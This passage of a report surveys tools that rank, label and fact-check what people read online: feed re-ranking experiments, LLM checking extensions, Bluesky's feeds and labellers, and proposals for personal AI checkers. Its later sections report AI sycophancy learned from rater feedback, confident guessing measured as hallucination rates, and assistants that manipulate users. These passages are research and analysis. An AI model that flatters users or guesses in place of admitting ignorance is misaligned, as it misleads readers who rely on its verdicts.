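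These changes are small, and the estimates are imprecise. The effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The researchers calculate that 2.11 points is about as much as Americans' feelings towards the other party typically cool in three years. Nobody knows how long the change lasted after the extension stopped working. People also reported less anger and sadness while reading the calmer feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

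Still, the study is good evidence that the order of a feed affects how people feel about their opponents. The researchers assigned feeds at random, and the two treatments shifted people's feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts. Researchers who wanted only favorable results could have left out the second treatment, which made people colder toward their opponents.

### Six months on three platforms

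The Prosocial Ranking Challenge extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the same election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17,095 people installed the extension and that 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. The researchers assigned each person either to the normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankers, three of which had won a competition among research teams.

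| Ranker | What it changed | Effect on hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and outrage | Fell by 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that went against the usual image of either party | Not significant |
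| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on public affairs with ones that an LLM expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics | Fell by 0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five rankers, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people cooled towards their own side. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.11 points from Piccardi's earlier study, but that figure measures only how much participants warmed to the other party.

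The result on hostility is also less secure because the researchers tested ten main outcomes, of which three showed significant effects. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% threshold. But the researchers chose the outcomes in advance, and the estimates for all five rankers pointed in the same direction.

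The rankers reduced daily time on Facebook by about 22 seconds and on Reddit by 12, but increased time on X by 19. Piccardi and colleagues had found no significant change in time spent on X. Platforms often have a commercial reason to avoid healthier feeds, but these results suggest that the cost would be small, at least for interventions of this strength.

People reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms with the new feeds, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these two may have pushed out posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow. Add News reduced hostility the most but also worsened user experience the most. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic feed reduced hostility nearly as much without significantly worsening user experience, so there doesn't have to be a trade-off.

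Add News filled up to 15% of people's feeds with posts from reputable outlets for months, and its designers meant it to improve knowledge of the news. Unexpectedly, it had no significant effect on that knowledge, and neither did any other ranker. Neither experiment tested whether people could tell true posts from false ones. NewsGuard's trial tested something close to that and found no improvement, so there is still no good evidence that a browser extension in ordinary use makes readers better judges of what is true.

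### Who chose the standard

Participants in both experiments agreed to install an extension and could remove it, but they didn't choose what it did. The researchers assigned rankers at random and decided which posts counted as hostile, which 95 news sources were credible and what the average Republican would find valuable. Random assignment was necessary because people who choose different treatments can't be compared fairly. But control over the feed passed from the platform to the researchers, and readers had no more say than before in how posts were ranked.

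When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed changes that hadn't happened. This helps the experiment, because people who don't know what the researchers expect can't adjust their answers to match, but it would be a serious weakness in a product. The extension made people feel warmer or colder towards their political opponents, depending on a setting that the researchers controlled. A company that bought a popular re-ranking extension could change such a setting overnight, and its users probably wouldn't notice. Nobody else would see their feeds, so journalists would have no public record to check, unlike with Community Notes.

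Because an LLM does the scoring, the same method could let readers write the instructions themselves, see which posts the extension had moved and restore any of them. Neither experiment gave readers this control, so the two experiments can't show whether people would ask for a less hostile feed or keep one they enjoyed slightly less. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge excluded from its analysis 45% of the people who installed its extension, because they had removed it within a week or had completed no survey.

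### Most checkers wait for a question

The re-rankers scored every political post automatically, but for hostility rather than accuracy. Extensions that check accuracy mostly wait for the reader to start them. Kronhardt, Lehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The Proactive Gap*, screened 951 records in the Chrome and Firefox stores between May and July 2025 and reviewed the 34 extensions that used an LLM to process web pages or readers' questions. The great majority did nothing until the reader started them, and few put their answers into the page. The review identified six groups of features, including customisation, how the extension opens and how it displays its output.

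The extension Aletheia, by Sallami and Aïmeur (2026), checks a claim when the reader clicks its icon and enters the text. GPT-4 turns the claim into a search, and the program fetches ten Google results and discards any from 1,044 sites listed as unreliable. An LLM then decides whether each remaining source supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. GPT-4 combines these judgments into a verdict of real, fake or not enough information, with a confidence score. If the score is below 50 out of 100, the program rewrites the search and tries again, for up to three rounds. The reader chooses the claim, but the developers chose the model, the list of sites and the threshold of 50.

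The Verification Assistant, described in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026), gives its users more to adjust. It is part of a Chrome plugin for journalists and fact-checkers that has more than 140,000 users. A user submits the address of an article or post, and the tool returns earlier fact-checks, warnings about the source and highlighted sentences that seem subjective or manipulative. Sliders let the user set how confident the software must be before it highlights a sentence.

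A slider lets users change how many sentences the software highlights, but not how well it chooses them. The detector for persuasion techniques averaged 23.7 across its 23 techniques and nine languages, on a scale where 100 means no misses and no false alarms. The browser code is public, but the code for the server that passes requests to the detectors is in a private repository. The assistant avoids a single verdict of true or false, which suits professionals who want leads to follow up but would be less useful to readers in a hurry.

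A tool's warnings are more trustworthy when it waits for a question, as Grok does, because readers ask about posts they already doubt. But it won't reach readers who fully believe a false post, since they have no reason to ask. An extension that checked everything would reach them too, but it would raise more false alarms, and somebody would have to pay for an LLM to read every post.

### What the platform can still do

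An extension that works without a platform's consent still depends on how the platform builds its site. The re-rankers intercepted messages in the specific formats that Facebook, Reddit and X used. A redesign can break such an extension overnight, even if the company doesn't intend it, and a volunteer developer may take weeks to notice and fix the problem. Even Trustnet, which needs only web addresses, required special rules for several sites. Platforms that invite outside tools, as Bluesky does, remove much of this work.

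Phones are a bigger obstacle. Both re-ranking experiments worked only in desktop browsers, and Stray and colleagues note that most social media use happens on mobile devices, where they couldn't change the feeds. A browser extension can't change what a phone app shows, so re-ranking the feed there requires the company's cooperation or a replacement app.

These tools also put the reader's privacy at risk, because they send at least part of what the reader sees to someone else's server to re-rank a feed or check a page. Trustnet sends the addresses of links the reader comes across. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge collected 196 million feed items and 84 million actions, such as likes and shares, from participants who had consented. But a Facebook feed can also contain posts that a reader's friends meant only for friends, and those friends haven't consented. If an outside company hosts the LLM,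 it also receives the text, so a reader trying to escape one company's control may give another a detailed record of her political reading.

A model on the reader's own device would avoid this. The personalised AI of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues could in principle run there, since it learns from one person and needn't share what it learns. But a model small enough to run on the device would probably make more mistakes, and it would use the reader's computing power.

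### What US law allows

Platforms can also use their terms of service to stop an extension. X forbids scraping, the automated collection of its content, without its written consent, and Meta has a similar rule. In 2021 Facebook used its terms against Louis Barclay, a British developer whose extension Unfollow Everything let people empty their feeds by unfollowing all their friends, groups and pages at once. The company closed his accounts and sent him a letter demanding that he stop, and he withdrew the tool without the dispute going to court. The threat of a lawsuit can be enough to stop a developer who works alone.

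A reader's permission doesn't always protect the developer. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company had accessed Facebook with its users' consent and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the company had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The developer of an extension that only rearranges posts already delivered to the reader's browser has a better argument, because the developer need not access Facebook's computers. But the extension might still break the terms the reader accepted when she opened her account.

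In May 2024, Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, sued Meta before releasing a new version of Unfollow Everything. He asked a federal court in California to declare that the release would be lawful. He relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which is best known for protecting platforms from liability for what their users post but also protects people who give others the technical means to restrict access to material they find objectionable. Zuckerman argued that this protection covers a tool for emptying one's own feed.

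The court dismissed *Zuckerman v. Meta* as premature that November because Zuckerman had not finished building the tool. The judge left him free to sue again. The ruling did not decide whether section 230 protects such extensions. Under its reasoning, developers must build a tool, and perhaps expose themselves to a lawsuit, before a court will say whether it is legal.

Even if Zuckerman's argument is right, it would cover some of these extensions better than others. An extension that hides posts the reader objects to fits the words "restrict access" well. One that moves posts further down fits less clearly, because the reader can still scroll to them. A ranker that adds news stories the reader never asked for restricts nothing, so its maker would need a different defence.

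A ruling in August 2026 made section 230 less useful to small defendants. Meta and TikTok had appealed against lower-court decisions that limited their protection under the law. According to MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals because section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued. A defendant who raises it early and loses therefore generally has to go through the rest of the case before appealing. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that this burden will also fall on services without Meta's money. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a developer who relied on the clause about filtering tools. Even if she was right about the law, she might run out of money before an appeals court could rule in her favour.

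## Bluesky: feeds and labels chosen by the user

Bluesky, a social network much like X, publishes its posts as an open stream and lets outsiders rank and label them, whereas browser extensions have to work around platforms that never agreed to them. Each Bluesky user picks whose rankings and labels to apply, though most seem to keep the company's defaults. The alternatives depend largely on unpaid volunteers.

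### The middleware proposal

In 2020 a Stanford University group that included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed opening large platforms to middleware, third-party services that sit between a platform and its users and rank, filter or label content as each user chooses. The platform would still host posts and connect people, but would no longer be the only one deciding what they see. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) summarises the case for it. A civil rights organisation could offer a ranking based on its own values, and a news organisation could add fact-checks. A reader who disliked one service could switch to another and stay connected to her friends.

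The group argues that when a few companies decide what billions of people see, a government that wants to suppress some kind of speech only has to pressure those few. It would have more trouble with dozens of competing services. But US officials restricted the use of NewsGuard's ratings through the advertising agencies that bought them, which suggests that many small services would be no safer if they all depended on the same few customers.

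Critics ask who would pay for these services, since each provider has to run its own servers and may earn nothing. They also worry about privacy, because each new service gives another company or hobbyist data on what people read. Users accustomed to a platform's polished recommendations may find the alternatives worse or tire of choosing between them.

Readers may also choose filters that confirm what they already believe. The mother who half believes the flu-vaccine post could subscribe to a labeller, run by opponents of vaccines, that would mark the correction as false. This wouldn't help her child, though it may satisfy people worried about concentrated power, since her choice would change only what she sees.

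Bluesky is the largest working test of these arguments. It began in 2019 as a Twitter initiative, became a separate company, and opened to the public in February 2024. Zhou and colleagues report that it has more than 45 million users and over 100,000 custom feeds.

### How a custom feed works

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, a published set of rules for storing and exchanging posts that any software can use. A new post goes to the server that holds its author's account. A program called a relay gathers new posts, likes and other actions from all these servers into one public stream, the "firehose". Anyone can offer a feed by running a feed generator, a program that reads the firehose and picks out posts.

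A user can pin a feed in her Bluesky app. Each time she opens the feed, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed generator, which returns a ranked list of posts for Bluesky to display. According to *Paper Skygest* (2026), Bluesky places no constraints on what the list contains. The feed the paper describes, also called Paper Skygest, shows each user posts about academic papers from accounts she follows, newest first.

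Unlike the re-ranking extensions on X, a feed generator can choose from every public post, and the platform's own app displays the result.

Most feeds are much simpler than Paper Skygest and collect any post that contains certain words or hashtags. A keyword feed about flu vaccines would pick up the misleading post along with the replies correcting it. Other feeds apply a standard for sources. One of the largest news feeds accepts posts only from organisations its operator has verified, so a reader who pins it chooses that operator's judgement of publishers, much as NewsGuard's subscribers choose NewsGuard's.

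### Ignore, warn or hide

A labeller is a Bluesky account whose owner has registered it as a labelling service and published a list of its labels. The service reads the firehose, or responds to users' reports, and attaches labels to posts, profiles or whole accounts. It publishes the labels as another public stream, and the app applies the labels from labellers the user subscribes to.

The user has three settings for each label. "Ignore" shows the label as a badge and otherwise leaves the post unchanged. "Warn" puts a warning she can click past in front of the post. "Hide" removes the post from her feeds. The labeller suggests a setting, which she can change.

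If a group of paediatricians ran a labeller and marked the flu post "misleading statistic", one subscriber could hide every post with that label, while another could read them with the badge showing. Unlike a Community Note, the label would need no approval from other users, but only subscribers would see it.

Few third-party labellers have tried anything like this. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024), a study of the network's first months as a public platform, found 62 registered labellers on 1 May 2024, six weeks after the company first allowed them. Only 36 had issued any labels, and 16 were not working. None of the five most active judged whether claims were true. The most active by far had marked about 1.36 million posts whose images lacked a proper text description for blind users, and the next four labelled screenshots, animated GIFs, AI imagery and spoilers for a video game.

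In the same data, labellers competed very little with one another. Only 3.2% of labelled items had labels from more than one service, and only nine items had the same label from two different services. This is partly because each service invents its own wording, but most had chosen different subjects. If there is only one fact-checking service, readers can't compare it with another or replace it with a better one. These figures are from a very early stage, and the market may have changed.

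Bluesky may also have had less demand for accuracy labels than X. Quelle and Bovet (2024) found that 0.14% of links on the network up to May 2024 led to sites that a ratings service associates with fake news, conspiracy theories or propaganda. Most of the news sources people shared leaned left. A count of links misses posts without them, such as the flu post, but the findings suggest that Bluesky has not yet tested middleware on a public as divided as X's.

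### What the company still decides

Every user is subscribed to Bluesky's own labeller and cannot unsubscribe. Users can adjust how the app treats many of its labels, such as those for nudity or rudeness, but not a few others. Only Bluesky's labeller can issue the takedown label, which removes a post or an entire account from Bluesky's systems.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes separate labellers that Bluesky runs for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with legal demands from their governments. Each labeller applies to everyone who connects from that country, and users cannot turn it off. Germany's had issued 68 labels, Turkey's 31 and Brazil's 16, nearly all of them to hide a post or an account. India's and Russia's had issued none.

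Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025) apply only to people who use the company's app and services, while other apps on the AT Protocol set their own terms. In October 2026 the company began testing an inbox where users can follow reports and strikes against their accounts, according to Campbell's *Bluesky now has a dedicated 'moderation inbox'* (2026).

Because the company's labels are public, Singh and colleagues could audit about 10.7 million that it put on posts in 2025. Roughly 94% concerned sexual content or nudity, and none of the 13 kinds of label marked a claim as false.

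The researchers judged 1,000 labelled posts, divided about equally among nine kinds of label, and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. Weighting the results by how often the service uses each label raises the figure to about 95%, because the labels for pornography are both the most common and the most reliable. The researchers agreed less often with labels that need human judgement, accepting only 51% of the "rude" labels and 67% of the "intolerant" ones, though they saw replies without the surrounding conversations, which would have made some insults hard to recognise.

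They then judged 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled six. That is 22%, but with so few harmful posts the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 42%. All six had automated labels, which software applies to most sexual images within seconds. Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 posts that called for a human-applied label. When moderators label a post as rude, they typically do so more than eight days after it went up.

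No comparable audit of third-party labellers seems to exist. Singh and colleagues left them for future work, and the earlier study from 2024 reports only that the creator of the video-game labeller had trouble with false positives. Subscribers therefore have little to judge a labeller by except its description and their own experience of it.

### Most users keep the defaults

Pins are private, so nobody outside the company can count how many people have pinned a feed. Researchers instead count "likes" on feeds, which are public. Quelle and Bovet found that 139,000 of about five million users, or 2.8%, had liked at least one feed by May 2024.

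Zhou and colleagues collected 88,302 Bluesky feeds in early 2026 and had counted about 33 million accounts on the network. The feeds had 1.32 million likes. Even if each like came from a different account, only about 4% of accounts would have liked a feed. But many accounts are dormant, and people can use a feed without liking it, so the share of active users who use feeds is probably higher.

The best figure for active use covers a single popular feed, For You, which finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows her what else they liked. Its developer, who goes by Spacecowboy, reports in *serving the for you feed* that about 72,000 people open it each day, while about a million Bluesky users like something on a typical day. Roughly 7% of active users therefore open For You, which became the most liked custom feed on the network in 2026.

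Use of custom feeds is highly concentrated. About 44% of the feeds that Zhou and colleagues collected had no likes. Among the rest, the median feed had three likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. The feed builders they interviewed partly blamed Bluesky, saying the app does little to tell new users that custom feeds exist. One complained that the list of suggested feeds had hardly changed in two years and was entirely in English. Another had sent thousands of messages to strangers to explain how feeds work.

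Bluesky also has better data for its own Discover feed, since it can see what people click and view. It recently began to share detailed interaction data with outside developers, which makes the competition fairer but strengthens the privacy objection. One developer of feed-building tools told the researchers that he or she would rather nobody collected the data.

Bluesky users who stick with the default feeds can still control what they see. They can choose a plain feed of the accounts they follow, newest first, and *A complete guide to Bluesky* (Suder, 2024) explains how to make it the main feed and remove Discover. Counting custom feeds would miss this choice.

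### Who keeps the feeds running

For You runs on a gaming computer in Spacecowboy's living room. Electricity, a small rented server and two web addresses cost about $30 a month. Renting an equivalent machine would cost $245. Spacecowboy calculates that a version of the ranking formula that needs less computation would let the same computer serve every active user on Bluesky.

This is a strong reply to critics who doubted that outsiders could afford to compete with a platform's recommendations. But the $30 doesn't include the developer's time, and the feed only compares people's likes. A service that checked claims would have to find the study behind the flu post and have an LLM or a person read it. Li and Bakker had to limit the output of their note-writing program for X because of that kind of cost.

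Most feed builders also can't do what Spacecowboy did. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed builders and two developers of feed-building tools. Only three of the 24 builders had built their own systems, and the others relied on a few tools such as SkyFeed, Graze and Bluesky Feed Creator. Some didn't fully understand the search patterns in their own feeds and avoided changing them for fear of breaking them.

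Some builders set up a feed and leave it alone, while others treat it as a community, blocking spammers, welcoming newcomers and deciding which posts belong. Labellers are harder to set up than feeds because there is no simple tool for making them, and one builder had to ask other people to write the code.

The tools are short of money. One developer, whose tool hosts thousands of feeds, had about 150 sponsors and once received a $1,000 grant from Bluesky, but donations stopped covering the server costs after a surge of new users around the US elections. In March 2026 SkyFeed's developer announced that the service was "struggling". SkyFeed hosts more feeds than any other tool, so if it closed, a great many feeds would stop working until their owners rebuilt them elsewhere. Weeks later Graze and its two competitors jointly appealed for support.

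Advertising earns feed builders a little money. The operator of the verified news feed made an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 in a year through Graze, approved each advertisement personally and gave about half the money to other developers on the protocol. Other builders refuse to profit from posts and artwork that belong to other people. Graze's *Bluesky Custom Feeds* gives a figure of 12 million users, but with about a million people active on a given day, that can't be a count of regular readers.

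### Describing a feed to an AI

In March 2026 Bluesky introduced Attie, a separate app that builds a feed from a plain-language request, so users don't need to write search patterns. The Next Web's *Bluesky's new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026) reports that Attie runs on Anthropic's Claude and was open only to invited users at first. Zhou and colleagues note that it was still in testing in September and that users couldn't reach it from the main Bluesky app.

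People often find it hard to say what they want, even in plain language. Someone who asks for a feed of "important news" may not have considered whether she wants opinion pieces or sarcasm. Popowski, Wu and colleagues call this the articulation gap in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), where they tested an LLM that interviews users about such details. Their 400 participants first described a feed on their own. The LLM then interviewed half of them, while the other half used similar written guidance to revise their descriptions themselves.

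In the interview group, 48% preferred the new feed to their first attempt, 29% preferred the first and 23% had no preference. In the other group, preferences split almost evenly, so the questions seem to have helped more than the extra time or advice. The researchers did not measure whether the posts in the feeds were true.

AT Protocol's *MySky* describes a more transparent tool from Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The tool launched on Bluesky in September 2026, and its settings panel shows the whole ranking process as it runs. This addresses a weakness of the re-ranking experiments, in which most participants couldn't tell that their feeds had changed.

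### When a feed changes hands

A Bluesky user can easily leave a feed by unpinning it or a labeller by unsubscribing. She keeps her account and followers, and can pick another feed or labeller if a good one exists. The protocol also lets her use a different company's app. X has only one system of notes, so a reader who distrusts it cannot switch to another.

But users leave only if they notice a problem. One builder Zhou and colleagues interviewed turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another pointed out that they could sell a feed to someone with an agenda and "no one would ever know". A volunteer with rising server bills and thousands of subscribers has a reason to accept such an offer.

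Labellers carry a similar risk, and anonymous people run some of them, including the AI-imagery labeller from 2024. Outsiders could compare a labeller's decisions before and after a sale, because its labels are public. Most feeds reveal nothing about how they choose posts. Publishing the exact keywords would help subscribers but also show spammers which words to add, so Zhou and colleagues suggest showing examples of posts that a feed includes and posts that it leaves out.

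## Proposals for a personal AI that checks what you read

A personal AI checker would read along with its owner and judge what she reads according to her instructions, whereas Bluesky users choose among feeds and labels that other people make. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published designs for such tools in December 2025 and January 2026. Nobody seems to have built a complete version, but parts of several already work, and checking anything that thousands of people read would cost little. It is harder to make a checker that serves its owner without simply agreeing with her. A checker that runs on a company's hosted model also depends on that company's choices, whatever settings its owner picks.

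### Context notes on any page

The design closest to a working tool is "community notes for everything". Someone reading a news article would see a small card beside a doubtful claim, with the missing context and links to a longer explanation. An AI system would write the card, and a classifier would predict whether a large consensus of readers would find it helpful. If so, the card could appear immediately, and readers' later ratings would show how accurate the classifier was.

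This would avoid the wait for ratings that delays X's notes, but it would also remove the human vote that stops most bad notes. The classifier would also consider where the content appears and who is likely to read it. A correction to the flu-vaccine post might appear on a general parenting site but not on a site for opponents of vaccines, whose readers need it most.

Forethought guesses that checking a tweet-length post and writing a note would take about 1,000 tokens, the short pieces of text AI companies charge by, and cost 1 to 10 cents. Current prices fit that estimate. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol and $40 for the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra, or 1 to 4 cents per 1,000. But the estimate leaves out the text the model reads. Reading 20,000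 tokens of search results to find the study behind the flu post would add 4 cents with Sol and 16 cents with Astra.

This cost is almost nothing per reader when 10,000 people share it, but someone who wanted 200 posts a day checked just for her would pay $10 to $40 a day. The affordable version is therefore a shared service that writes one note for everybody. Its users would choose the service but have no control over its verdicts.

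Forethought expects the obstacles to be more social than technical. It asks whether enough people would adopt the notes, and whether they would trust good versions and not distorted ones. The nearest prototypes are the AI note writers on X, including X's own Community Writer, which already uses models to predict what raters will approve. Hypothes.is and Margin let people attach comments to web pages, but neither requires approval from people who usually disagree.

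### Track records for public figures

"Reliability tracking" would rate people and organisations instead of single posts. For a politician, the software would collect public statements and sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. An LLM would judge whether the claims match primary sources, whether the predictions came true and whether the politician kept the promises on time. Each kind of statement would get its own rating. Readers could open the individual judgements and adjust the method. They might learn, for example, that a senator is reliable on farming but over-promises on tax.

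Forethought estimates that one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. At GPT-6.2 Sol's output price, judging 300 statements at 2,000 tokens each would cost $6, and 10,000 statements at 5,000 tokens each would cost $500. As with notes, the cost makes sense if many readers share the result.

Errors would be a bigger problem than cost. If 5% of a scrupulous official's statements were false and the LLM judged 90% of statements correctly, only about a third of the statements it marked false would actually be false, as with the checker that scanned 1,000 posts. Overall ratings would still be useful for comparison, because a habitual liar would score much worse, but anyone who quoted a single mark against the official would probably be repeating a mistake.

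Forethought lists several other difficulties. Many statements are vague, and it suggests averaging over the plausible readings. Under that method, the Singapore Democratic Party's claim of a "rising proportion" of layoffs would have earned partial credit, whereas under Singapore's law one false reading is enough for a correction order. Speakers could protect their scores by saying only dull things or by deleting old posts, so the tool would have to track both. People with low ratings might sue, attack the ratings or launch rival tools, and Forethought's main response is to publish the method.

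For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users name the sources they trust. Ratings would then differ between users instead of forming a shared public record. A reader who trusted only anti-vaccine sites would get a tracker that rated those sites' authors as reliable. Forethought says early prototypes exist but names none. The nearest commercial product is NewsGuard, which relies on human analysts and rates publishers rather than individual speakers.

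### Rhetoric, sources and second thoughts

Another design from December would underline misleading passages as a person reads, including loaded phrases, selective quotations and statistics that misrepresent their sources. Each mark would open a one-line explanation, and readers could hide the kinds of marks they found annoying. Writers could run the same check on their own drafts.

Forethought assumes that a person reads 600 sentences in an hour and that the tool makes five LLM calls per sentence, with 1,000 tokens per call. Checking an hour's reading would then take 3 million tokens and cost $30 to $120 at GPT-6.2's output prices, though Forethought thinks five calls is probably excessive. Accuracy may be a bigger limit than cost for now, since the Verification Assistant that journalists use is still poor at detecting persuasion techniques.

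"Provenance tracing" would break a text into claims, follow each claim's citations back to the original data and score every source on the way. Where an author cites nothing, as in the flu post, the software would have to infer the source. It would also look for circular citations, which might have caught Grok's error about the Boston protest footage. But Forethought warns that mistakes build up when an LLM works through a chain. If it handles each link correctly 95% of the time, it will get all five links in a chain right only 77% of the time.

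Forethought's January designs, from what it calls a rough research note, concern a reader's decisions as well as her beliefs. They include a tutor, a writer of decision briefs and a coach for thinking through personal problems. A recommender would ask users days later which posts had been worth reading and use their answers to choose new ones. A "guardian angel" would watch someone's mail, chats and documents and step in when she was about to do something she might regret, such as forwarding the flu post to her child's school. Forethought says the guardian angel should aim for "endorsement later, not momentary impulse". It also warns of "fallen angels", similar tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices.

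### Whom the checker should serve

Suppose the mother who doesn't want lectures about vaccines asks such an assistant whether the flu post is true. An assistant that served only her momentary wishes might reassure her, but the correction is in her considered interest. The company running the model and the public also have a stake in the answer.

The best argument for a personal AI following its user's momentary wishes is that nobody else then decides what is good for her. But her wishes conflict, because she doesn't want to be lectured and yet has asked a question. An answer chosen to please her would be useless as a check.

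*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) expects AI assistants to put their makers first by default, though few people openly argue that they should. Large platforms already have the users, the data and billions invested in AI. The paper compares a good assistant to a lawyer, who represents one client, and today's platforms to a go-between who deals with both sides and takes a cut. Feeds now influence people through weak statistical nudges, and most people get their news from several places. An assistant that read the web for its user would control both what she saw and how it was presented, and would know her as well as a close friend does.

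Kapoor and colleagues argue for "agent advocates", assistants that act only for the user and run on her device or in an encrypted private cloud. An advocate could combine feeds from several networks and block tracking. It could also pay for articles, which would help it check claims when the best evidence is behind a paywall.

The authors concede that platforms' assistants may be more convenient and secure, and that hundreds of millions of people already choose company chatbots. No one has solved the technical problem of making an assistant reliably loyal. A start-up that sells advocates would have the same reasons to exploit its users as any other company, and earlier attempts to decentralise online services have often failed. These are good reasons to doubt that advocates will win the market, but weaker reasons to prefer the platforms' assistants, which are not reliably loyal either and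 start with a conflict of interest.

Aiming for the user's considered interest requires finding out what it is, and Forethought admits that people may struggle to say which posts were worthwhile, even afterwards. A more serious weakness is that its method relies on people's later approval, which is a reasonable test of whether a feed wasted their time but not of whether its claims were true. Someone misled by an assistant may still be happy with it a week later, just as the chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory in Costello and colleagues' experiment gained people's trust.

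The remaining duty is to other people. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) starts from agency law, which governs people who act on others' behalf, and proposes training agents to be loyal to their users except where that would break the law. This limit does little to protect information quality, since most false posts are legal. If the mother asked for a persuasive post based on the 40% figure, a loyal assistant could write it and mislead thousands of people without breaking any law. Kapoor and colleagues accept that advocates would not solve the problem of malicious users and might embolden those users. Forethought notes that people can endorse their own choices even when those choices are bad for the world, but is inclined to think it better overall if people choose well by their own standards.

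A sensible division lets the reader decide what she sees and when the assistant interrupts her, but not whether it reports a false claim as true. It can use only sources she trusts if she asks, and attribute the verdict to them. It should also refuse to help her deceive others. A broader duty to improve her opinions for the public's sake would be dangerous because it would work like a government correction notice that only one person could see, which journalists and courts could not check. Forethought's guardian angel raises a similar issue because it could optionally report problems to an outside party. This is a safeguard if the user picks the party, but surveillance if a company or a state does.

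### Telling users what they want to hear

Training can make even an assistant designed for the user's considered interest sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with the user. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then reward the model for producing the kinds that score well. Raters tend to favor agreement, so models learn to agree. Lange, drawing on several experiments, describes sycophancy as a systematic result of this training, whatever the developer's business model. A developer who earns money from keeping users engaged has a further reason to leave it in place.

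Personalisation makes this worse. X shows the same Community Note to everyone, but a personal checker can infer from a reader's history which answer she would like. The experiment with personalised models suggests that this answer would sway her. It is less clear how large the problem is for fact-checking, because Lange's argument is philosophical and includes no estimate of how often a checker changes its verdict to suit the person asking.

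Lange also explains that users seldom notice the drift because each reply can look helpful on its own. The drift appears only in data from many users over months, which the developer has and the user doesn't. Lange therefore argues that developers have a duty to look for such patterns, but admits that this requires watching users more closely. The assistant that Kapoor and colleagues propose would protect the reader from surveillance by running privately on her own device, but nobody could then compare her conversations with other people's and see that hers had gone wrong.

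Ordinary user ratings wouldn't expose the problem either, since people like agreement. Lange distinguishes signals that track a user's benefit from satisfaction scores, which track it imperfectly, and engagement measures, which are tied to revenue. Relying on satisfaction scores is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the scores are misleading and doesn't fix them because that would reduce engagement. Using engagement measures is a conflict of interest even if no user is harmed, just as a trustee does wrong by investing a client's money in his own venture even if it makes a profit.

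Sycophancy strengthens views that a reader already holds, but an assistant can also give her new ones. Kapoor and colleagues point out that even autocomplete software with built-in opinions can influence people's beliefs. People also tend to follow a chatbot's verdict when it is wrong, as He, Horne and Nevo found. An assistant's loyalty therefore doesn't protect a reader from its mistakes, and she may be less watchful if she thinks it is on her side.

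### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

One such mistake is a confident answer to a question the model can't answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with factual questions in fields such as health, law and business. The firm calls its measure the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. This means that when Astra failed to give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, instead of a partial answer or none.

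Knowledgeable models can still guess often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong. The remaining 9% were partial answers or refusals, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Excluding partial answers, about 87% of its answers were right. A more cautious model that answered only 60% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest Artificial Analysis has recorded, would get fewer than 2% of the questions wrong, and about 97% of its answers would be right.

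For most fact-checking, the cautious model would be the better choice, because a reader can look elsewhere if it declines to answer but has no warning if it guesses. But DeVerna and colleagues found that an unsure verdict can make people more likely to believe a false headline. A checker should therefore explain what evidence it couldn't find, so that readers don't take its uncertainty as mild support.

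These figures measure recall, and a checker that searches the web can rely less on its memory. They are most relevant to claims that appeared an hour ago, for which a search may find nothing useful. The model must then either report that or guess.

Size does not seem to be the obstacle, since LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. It probably declines most questions because a model that small can't store many facts, but this would suit a private checker that rarely relied on its own memory and searched for everything else.

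### Settings on top of someone else's model

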